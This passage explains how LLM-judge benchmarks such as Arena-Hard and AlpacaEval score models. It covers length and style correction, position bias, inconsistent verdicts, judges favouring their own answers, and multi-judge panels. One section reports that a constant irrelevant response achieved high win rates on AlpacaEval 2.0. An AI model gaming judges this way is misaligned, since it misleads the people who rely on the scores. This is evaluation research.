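Arena-Hard's judge chooses among five labels, and a big loss lowers a model's score more than a small one. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this weighting helps to separate models. The benchmark then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each model's record into a strength. That step alone cannot reorder the models, because each model is compared only with the baseline. The extra weight for strong verdicts can change the order, as it did for P and Q.

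Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* instead uses a graded scale from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.125. Those steps would result if the five labels were worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and each score averaged the verdicts from both orders. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.68 there and 82.6 out of 100 on the leaderboard that Li and colleagues published. Both use a GPT-4 judge and the same baseline, so the gap probably comes mostly from how they convert verdicts into scores. A model judged slightly better than the baseline every time would score only 0.75 on the graded scale.

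Extra weight for strong preferences has little effect if the judge rarely expresses them. Li and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus was much less likely than GPT-4 Turbo to call an answer "significantly better", even when a mistake in code or mathematics had ruined the other. The same formula can therefore produce wider gaps between models' scores under one judge than under another.

AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability instead of a label, so there is also a choice of how to turn that probability into a score. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models with one another and scored the same judgments in three ways: counting every probability above 50% as a full win, treating probabilities from 47.5% to 52.5% as ties, and using the probabilities as they were. Kendall's tau with Arena's ranking was 0.663, 0.674 and 0.684, respectively.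 These figures correspond to 32, 31 and 30 of the 190 model pairs being in a different order from Arena's. The three rules therefore gave slightly different rankings, but a difference of one or two pairs is too small to show that one rule is better.

### Grades or comparisons

The choice between grading answers and comparing them comes before scoring, because it determines what the judge has to decide. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used SAGE, a later benchmark for judges, to test how often the two methods agree. Thirteen judges assessed six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

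With GPT-5 as the judge, grades and direct comparisons gave the same result for 77.7% of pairs in the easy set, but only 41.5% in the hard set. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 68.5% and 32.5%. Since a pair can end in a win, a loss or a tie, 32.5% is about what random choices would produce. Equal grades probably explain part of the disagreement.

The easy set is more like a benchmark that ranks different models. But models next to each other in a ranking can be nearly as similar as the answers in the hard set, so their order may depend on which method the benchmark uses.

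### Estimating the result at equal length

At first, AlpacaEval's makers did not correct for the length of answers, because the human raters in their data also favoured longer ones. But the leaderboard was easy to exploit. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

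Their length-controlled win rate estimates what a model would have scored if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. The first step is to predict the judge's preferences with a logistic regression, a formula that adds up several influences and converts the total into a probability:

P(model wins) = L[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

where L(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). The three terms are:

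- **Model:** θₘ − θ_b is the difference in general strength between the ranked model and the baseline.
- **Length:** d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The number φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
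- **Instruction:** γₓ represents how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b shows how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

A computer finds the values that best predict the judge's actual preferences. The second step is to set the difference in length, d, to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears, leaving

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over all instructions of L[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ].

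For example, suppose the model term is −0.8, φ is 1, the instruction term is 0, and the model's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. Since tanh(−1) is about −0.76, the predicted chance of winning is L(−1.56), or 17%. Without the length term it is L(−0.8), or 31%.

The result still works like an ordinary win rate. Dubois and colleagues fit each model separately and reuse the same difficulty values, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the existing scores.

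The regression also has a penalty that keeps φ small. Without it, someone could exploit the correction by cutting answers short, because the regression would attribute the resulting losses to length. In a test with truncated GPT-4 answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%. The correction raised it to 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, so the penalty reduced this weakness but did not remove it.

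### What the correction did to the ranking

The table shows how requests for concise or detailed answers changed the scores before and after the correction.

| Ranked model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Usual: raw | Usual: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
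| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

By raw win rate, Claude 2.1 could beat GPT-4 just by writing more. It scored 24.4% when asked for detail, while GPT-4 scored 15.8% with no special request. After the correction, the same answers scored 30.3% and 30.2% respectively. When neither model was asked for detail, their raw win rates were nearly equal, at 15.7% for Claude 2.1 and 15.8% for GPT-4, but the correction put GPT-4 about five points ahead.

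Asking for detail still raised scores after the correction, but by less. Claude 2.1's corrected score rose by five points and GPT-4's by nearly four. The remaining gain could be bias that the formula did not remove, or the detailed answers could have been better.

Commercial models generally gained because many of them wrote shorter answers than the baseline, whose answers averaged 2,049 characters. This table shows some of the changes on the March 2024 leaderboard.

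| Ranked model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% | up 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B (open-weight) | 1,549 | 26.5% | 36.6% | up 5 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, best of 16 answers (open-weight) | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
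| Contextual AI's Mistral model (open-weight) | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |

GPT-3.5's win rate also more than doubled, from 9.2% to 19.3%. Snorkel's open-weight model had led the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by 19 points, but the two were level after the correction.

The models that lost the most places were open-weight models that developers had tuned on preferences between answers. Dubois and colleagues suggest that such models had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards longer answers. But the open-weight Qwen1.5 72B gained ten points, so the correction did not penalise models simply for being open-weight. Changes in rank can also exaggerate the effect near the bottom of the list, where Guanaco 13B lost 12 places after its score fell by only half a point.

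Preference tuning can also improve answers in ways unrelated to length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), tuning raised the AlpacaEval win rate of TÜLU 2 70B, an open-weight model, by 8.3 points, and by 7.0 points when the baseline's answers were of similar length.

Across 38 models, the correction raised Spearman's correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Xu and colleagues found a larger effect with 20 models. After the correction, the number of model pairs ranked in a different order than on Arena fell from 35 to 17. However, they used a version of Arena's ranking that already adjusted for style, which favours a benchmark that makes a similar adjustment.

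### When people also dislike short answers

A short answer can lose because it leaves out something useful, but a correction for length assumes that length is separate from quality. Hu and colleagues tested that assumption by having 25 language-model specialists compare answers with AlpacaEval's usual baseline. Five people assessed each part of the set of 805 instructions. The answers came from three models, which were asked for answers that were concise, detailed, or detailed, relevant and logical.

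| Model and request | Human win rate | Raw judge | Corrected judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 11.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 42.7% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 50.8% | 38.6% |

For GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers, the raw win rate was about 5 points above the human rate, and the length-corrected rate was 24 points above. The raw rate was closer to the human rate for all nine combinations of model and request, including the three not shown here. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable because length affects what people prefer.

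In their data, the correction distorted the distances between the nine combinations much more than the order. The combinations form 36 pairs, and the corrected scores order only one pair differently from the human votes. The raw scores also order one pair differently.

The gaps between scores still matter because they show how easily the order could change. People put Qwen's detailed answers 35 points above GPT-4 Turbo's concise ones, but that lead is only 3 points in the corrected scores. A slightly stronger model that wrote very short answers could have overtaken Qwen on the corrected scale even though people clearly preferred Qwen's answers.

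Hu and colleagues also found that adding words does not by itself raise a model's win rate. When they pasted GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times, its win rate fell below the 50% that a single copy would score. Li and colleagues found something similar on Arena-Hard, where asking GPT-3.5 to be "chatty" made its answers 10% longer but raised its score by only 0.7 points. Asking for detail made them 28% longer and raised the score by 6.7 points.

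Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five versions of each baseline answer, the shortest under 200 words and the longest between 800 and 1,000. With this method, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from the judge came within about one point of its win rates from human raters.

But AdapAlpaca also changes the baseline answers. The human win rate for GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers rose from 10.8% to 29.6% because the baseline answers were now short too. Those short baseline answers are weaker, with a raw win rate of 20.7% against the usual ones. A model that leaves out useful information is therefore compared with answers that do the same. This method and the length correction both estimate how good an answer is for its length, while the raw win rate estimates which answer people would choose.

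### Correcting for formatting

Arena-Hard has an optional style control that adds four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: the length of the answer and how often it uses headings, bold text and lists. The formula estimates how much each feature affects the verdicts and removes that effect from the models' scores.

Li and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style. Without the adjustment, the version told to write in detail scored 53.5 and the ordinary version 44.5. With it, the ordinary version led 41.7 to 39.8. The range across all five versions shrank from 16 points to about 7. A version told to use more formatting fell from 44.9 to 34.9, the lowest of the five. The adjustment may have gone too far there, or the instruction may have made the content worse.

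Style control also changed how well the benchmark matched human votes. Li and colleagues compared 20 models' scores with an Arena ranking that they had adjusted for the same features. Kendall's tau was 0.85 without style control and 0.94 with it, so the number of model pairs that the two rankings ordered differently fell from 14 to 6. The judge and people therefore agree well once both rankings leave out style, though people may still be right to value a clear layout.

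### Why the baseline model affects the order

Even if the judge is perfectly consistent, the choice of baseline affects how easy it is to tell two models apart. Suppose model A would beat model B 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if B is as strong as the baseline, A scores 60% against it and B scores 50%. Against a weaker baseline that B beats 95% of the time, A scores 96.6%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 1.6, so noise can more easily reverse the ranking.

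The baseline can also change the order if the judge's preferences are non-transitive, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The same three verdicts then give a different ranking for each baseline. With B as the baseline, A ranks first and C last. With C as the baseline, B ranks first and A last. With A as the baseline, C ranks first and B last.

A judge can produce such a cycle if it uses different criteria for different pairs. It might pick A over B because A is more accurate, B over C because B is more complete, and C over A because C is easier to follow.

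Xu and colleagues looked for cycles in AlpacaEval. Their judges compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. The table shows how often the verdicts on three models failed to form a consistent order. The "with ties" columns treat probabilities from 47.5% to 52.5% as ties, so they also count cases such as A beating B and B beating C while A and C tie.

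| Three ranked models | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5, with ties | GPT-3.5, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

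With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the problem was most common for the last group, whose models are closest in ability. GPT-3.5 looks much less consistent, but mainly because it often changed its preference when the order of the answers was swapped, so its preferences averaged near 50%. Complete cycles were rare with both judges.

Position bias also played a large part with GPT-4 Turbo. When it compared the three closest models, GPT-4 Turbo kept all its preferences after the swap on 217 instructions, and its verdicts were inconsistent on only one of those. They were inconsistent on 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's reasoning must also be a cause, since position bias cannot explain every case, but one case in 217 suggests that reasoning played a small part. Asking the judge to reason before deciding made it less sensitive to position, yet inconsistent cases rose from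 68 to 153.

### How much the order changed, and a possible remedy

Averaged over all 805 instructions, the win rates of the 20 models contained no complete cycles, but a single score per model could not reproduce them exactly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with the other, so equal scores would predict the same win rate for both against any third model. Against Claude 3 Opus, however, GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%.

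Changing the baseline reversed the order of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo led by 72% to 68% with Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, but GPT-4o led by 68% to 67% with Llama 3 70B as the baseline.

Xu and colleagues (ICML 2025) then used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models kept the same rank between any two rankings.

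These figures make the rankings look less stable than they are. If one model moves from first place to fifth, four others also change rank even though their order among themselves stays the same. Some changes may also be due to chance, since a one-point lead on 805 instructions is well within the margin of error. The study did not measure how often ranks change when the judge is rerun with the same baseline.

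Xu and colleagues propose replacing the single baseline with a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and combines the results using the Bradley–Terry formula. With the correction for length, the tournament reduced the number of pairs ranked differently than in Arena from 17 to 13 out of 190. Without the correction, the number fell from 35 to 30. Correcting for length therefore made more difference than replacing the single baseline.

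In a full tournament, adding a model to a list of 20 requires comparing it with 20 opponents instead of one. A variant called SWIM needs only about five. It starts with a random opponent, estimates the new model's strength, and then repeatedly chooses the remaining opponent closest to that estimate. Its ranking matched Arena's almost as well as the full tournament's did.

Neither method removes the inconsistency. The Bradley–Terry formula still gives each model one strength, so it averages over any cycles, and the result can depend on which opponents are in the tournament.

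### Newer judges

SAGE shows that newer judges still give inconsistent verdicts. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. Feng and colleagues count how many pairs get conflicting verdicts when the answers are swapped, and how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

| Judge | Conflicting pairs, easy set | Changes needed, easy set | Conflicting pairs, hard set | Changes needed, hard set |
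|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 1.1 | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | 14.3% | 2.2 | 43.6% | 6.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 4.4 | 46.4% | 7.7 |
| People | 14.5% | 2.2 | 33.2% | 6.5 |

Most of the changes needed come from the swap rather than cycles. Every conflicting pair needs at least one change. For GPT-5 on the hard set, 43.6% of 15 pairs is about 6.5 conflicts, which account for nearly all of the 6.7 changes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, conflicts account for about 3.8 of the 4.1 changes. This fits the earlier finding that few inconsistencies remain when the judge's preferences stay the same after the swap.

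The human figures come from 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders, so the figures include disagreement between people as well as any effect of position.

Some of the inconsistency may still arise because the judge's criteria change from pair to pair. When the judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair, conflicting pairs fell by 16.1% and the changes needed fell by 11.0%. This takes much less compute than a tournament, but most of the inconsistency remained.

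### A high score without an answer

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that giving the same irrelevant response to every instruction achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and a raw win rate of 76.9%.

This result concerns validity, meaning whether a score measures what it claims to measure. AlpacaEval's high correlation with Arena shows that it ranks ordinary models in nearly the same order as people do. But those models' answers were not designed to deceive the judge, so the correlation doesn't show that a high score always means helpful answers. The length-corrected score was also higher than the raw one, so adjusting for length did not protect against deception. When developers have a reason to cheat, a ranking is reliable only if someone reads at least some of the answers.

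### What benchmarks have changed since

The second version of Arena-Hard has 500 new difficult prompts and 250 for creative writing. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* also lists style control as a feature and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

Arena found that when a comparison started in the middle of a chat, human voters favoured a model from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier replies. In May 2026, along with its correction for left-hand answers, it added a term to its Bradley–Terry formula that estimates this advantage and removes it from the score, as the length correction does for length.

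Until September 2026, the steerability measure in Arena's ranking of agents recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made no mistakes received no credit, and making more mistakes gave a model more chances to succeed. The new version counts every turn that Arena can assess.

The ranking's measure of how well models use the command line had the same fault. It counted how many turns a model took to recover from an error and left out sessions without errors. Since October it has counted failures per command, so sessions without errors raise a model's score. Arena introduced its model judge at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the shift in models' results came from the new formula.

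## What happens when a different model is the judge

Replacing the judge changes the verdicts themselves, unlike changing the scoring formula. Ayyagari found that replacing the judge on Arena-Hard changed the ranks of far more models than rerunning the same judge did. Showing which judge is closest to what people prefer requires people's votes on the same answers, not just comparisons between judges.

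### Five judges and nine models

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which a person had chosen between answers from two of nine models. Five judges from three companies then compared the same answers in both orders. Han and Kim treated conflicting verdicts as ties.

Before collecting these verdicts, Han and Kim registered a prediction that the judges would disagree with voters on many single comparisons but rank the models in nearly the same order, with a median Kendall's tau above 0.8. The judges did disagree with voters on many comparisons, but the median tau was only 0.67.

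| Judge | Agreement on single comparisons (kappa) | Agreement on the ranking (tau) | Model pairs in a different order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas are low partly because Han and Kim used only votes that named a winner, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. If each judge and the voters chose the two sides about equally often, Flash-Lite agreed with the voter on roughly 70% of the comparisons in which it named a winner, and Luna on about 54%, which is little better than chance.

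The two larger Anthropic judges matched voters less well than the small Haiku did. They may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but Han and Kim did not test this. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have lowered its agreement with voters. But Haiku also ran without reasoning, so that setting alone doesn't make a judge disagree with voters.

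The study covers only nine models, so a judge that disagreed with voters equally often but at random could have produced any of the five taus. Each comparison also has only one vote, and the voter may have chosen the answer that most people would like less. Han and Kim had also planned to use a sixth judge, an open-weight model, but dropped it after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They say they did so because it would have required another hosting account. Without Luna, the median tau would have been 0.78, still below their threshold.

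### What a second judge adds

People without human votes often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this check with their three cheaper judges, one from each company. Among the nine models, 33 pairs had enough votes to study, and voters had a statistically clear favourite in 23 of them. The table shows how often the judges also found a clear favourite, and how often they chose the same one as the voters.

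| Source of the result | Clear favourite found, out of 23 | Same favourite as the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of the single judges' results were right, compared with 90% of the results that two judges shared. All of the improvement comes from Luna. Seven of Luna's 14 results were wrong, and requiring another judge to agree removed six of the seven. That requirement also left a result for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other did not improve accuracy, because each made only one mistake and it was the same one.

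If two judges often disagree, at least one must differ from the voters, but you can't tell which from the disagreement alone. If they agree, both may match the voters, or they may share a preference that voters don't have.

Collecting more verdicts did not make the weaker judges reliable. With only 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably identified the voters' favourite in 22 of the 23 pairs. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to do so in 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with the largest samples available, of up to 100 verdicts. In those pairs, their verdicts either favoured the other model or showed too little difference between the two.

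### Self-preference or better answers?

A model judge could differ from human voters by favouring its own answers. Zheng and colleagues looked for this bias in 2023. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 was the judge. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to tell whether self-preference existed.

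Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-preference as a model scoring its own answers higher than others' when people consider them equally good. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of other models and people better than chance. When they trained models to change this ability, the models that were better at recognizing their own text also showed stronger self-preference.

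The condition about equal quality matters, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that many studies subtract the scores a judge gives other models from the scores it gives itself, which mixes self-preference with real differences in quality. They propose measuring each answer's quality separately. For example, if a judge prefers its own answers in 70 of 100 comparisons and people prefer them in 60, only the extra 10 can be self-preference.

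*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges with human raters and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of related models. Arena reported in September 2026 that newer judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. At that rate, if people chose a judge's answer in 40 of 100 comparisons, the judge would choose it in 68. According to Han and Kim, Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 English comparisons from 2026, and most favoured both their own answers and those of sibling models.

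Voters are an imperfect standard, however, because if they are too easily impressed by a polished but wrong answer, a judge that rejects it will look biased. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoid this problem by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Models from four open-weight families compared answers to 194 prompts, giving 9,312 verdicts. No model judged its own answers, so the study measures preference for related models. The differences in the table are calculated from unrounded figures.

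| Family that wrote the answers | Win rate with a judge from the same family | Average win rate with the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Using each judge's scores alone would have given very different estimates of its bias toward its own family. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four families', and the other judges gave them a win rate of only 42.1%. The Yi judge gave them 49.7%, close to the 50.1% it gave the other families on average, so its scores alone would suggest almost no bias. The Qwen judge's scores alone would suggest a bias of 16 points, more than half of which reflects better answers.

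The average difference of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten of May 2026, so a judge related to one of two neighbouring models could reverse their order. The true preference may be stronger, because the judges changed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties.

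Judges may favor answers from related models partly because the text is more familiar. On average, a judge gave each token in a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave to tokens in other answers. Adjusting for this reduced the measured effect of family by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since clear writing could be both easier to predict and better.

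In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 2,000 answers by 20 other models from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average grades were within 0.25 points of each other. Judges that were better at recognising good answers were often no less biased towards their own. Having judges compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. But the two graders' marks for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so some of the pairs counted as equally good probably were not.

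The evidence for self-preference is weaker when answers can be checked by a program or against a known solution. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used such tasks and found that some self-preference occurs because the judge's own answers are better. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising text to meet checkable instructions and found little or no self-preference.

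A judge that wrongly chooses its own answer may not be favouring itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that could not solve a question may pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. When they allowed for this, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

### Commercial judges and open-weight models

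Most well-known benchmarks use a commercial judge, so a shared preference among such judges could distort comparisons between commercial and open-weight models. Han and Kim measured how much each judge raised or lowered the win rate of each company's models compared with the human votes. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with ties counted as half a win.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
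|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own companies' models, but Haiku marked Anthropic's down and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic over OpenAI. A judge's maker is therefore not enough to predict its preferences. Luna's verdicts were close to random, which alone would raise the Anthropic models, because voters had put them in the last three places. But randomness would not explain Luna's low scores for the Mistral and Alibaba models, which voters had put in the middle.

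All five judges rated the Mistral and Alibaba models lower than voters did. Each company had only one model in the study. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B is open-weight, but Mistral Medium is commercial and the judges marked it down by a similar amount, so the results don't show that judges penalize models for being open-weight. Neither model comes from a company that supplied one of the five judges, which could also explain the lower ratings. The sixth judge was open-weight and came from outside the three companies, so it might have helped to separate these explanations. Voters may also have overrated both models.

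Whatever the cause, the effect on results could be large. Based on Arena's figures, voters should prefer the open-weight Kimi K3 to the leading chat model about 44% of the time. A judge that marked Kimi K3 down as much as Opus marked down Qwen would put that figure at 25%, making a fairly close comparison look one-sided.

A benchmark can forbid judges from assessing models made by their own company. For Han and Kim's judges, this rule would have removed between 31% and 63% of the comparisons. It also would not have helped Qwen or Mistral, since no judge came from either company.

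A judge's preference for its own answers distorts the ranking less when those answers are used only as the baseline, as in AlpacaEval 2.0. The preference then lowers every ranked model's score, and it changes the order only if it lowers some scores more than others.

### Panels of judges

Verga and colleagues proposed averaging the verdicts of several judges from different companies. If one judge in a panel of three favours its own model by 9 points and the other two are neutral, the panel's bias is 3 points. Their panel of GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's Command R cost less than a seventh as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo.

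On the Arena-Hard prompts, the panel's ranking had a tau of 0.78 with Arena's, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4's ranking and between 0.68 and 0.73 for those of the panel's individual members. When judges marked answers to HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the panel agreed with human raters slightly less than Haiku, its best member, did (a kappa of 0.867 against 0.873).

In Han and Kim's study, the ranking from a majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78 with the human ranking. That was higher than for Opus, Sonnet or Luna alone, but lower than for Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. Three of the five judges came from Anthropic, so the panel was not balanced.

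The choice of panel members also affects the verdicts. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four model families with panels in which a judge was related to one of the two ranked models, and 18.5% of the outcomes differed. Each outcome covers a single pair of answers, so many of these differences may cancel out in a ranking.

### When shared errors defeat a panel

Averaging across judges removes a preference only if other judges lack it or lean the other way. Of Han and Kim's three cheaper judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite marked Anthropic's models down by about 11 points each and Luna marked them up by 24.5, so the average of the three is only 1 point too high. But all three marked down Mistral's and Alibaba's models, so the averages for those models are still 10 and 8 points too low.

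Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine judges from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

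effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With an error correlation (φ) of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. If their errors were unrelated (φ = 0), they would count as all nine. At φ = 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Using judges from different companies helped little, because their errors were nearly as correlated as those of judges from the same company. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

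The table compares the panel's majority vote with its most accurate member. Of the four tests, RewardBench is the closest to a ranking benchmark, because the judge chooses the better of two answers.

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
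| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

A panel can still be a sensible choice, because identifying the best judge requires some correct answers to check against. Verga and colleagues' panel also beat all three of its members on Arena-Hard. Kohli's results show that a panel is least useful when its members make the same mistakes or one of them is much better than the rest.

Shared disagreement with voters is harder to interpret. In Han and Kim's data, all three cheaper judges disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the comparisons where each named a winner, compared with an expected 3.5% if their disagreements were unrelated. Han and Kim also report that in Arena's analysis, when all twelve judges made the same choice, voters agreed only 60.6% of the time. When judges all disagree with a voter, they may all be wrong, or the voter may have made an unusual choice. When votes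 are combined for each pair of models, unusual votes average out, and Han and Kim's three judges shared only one wrong result out of 23.

### Giving better judges more weight

An ordinary panel counts a careless judge as much as a careful one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number for each judge to the Bradley–Terry formula. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the probability that judge k prefers A is

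P(judge k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ × (a − b)))

The number γₖ (gamma) measures how clearly a judge distinguishes strong models from weak ones. In one test with eight judges, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had a gamma of 3.5 and a small DeepSeek model had 0.05. If model A is one unit stronger than model B, Kimi should prefer A 97% of the time and the DeepSeek model only 51%. The method estimates the models' strengths and the judges' gammas together from the verdicts, so it needs no human votes.

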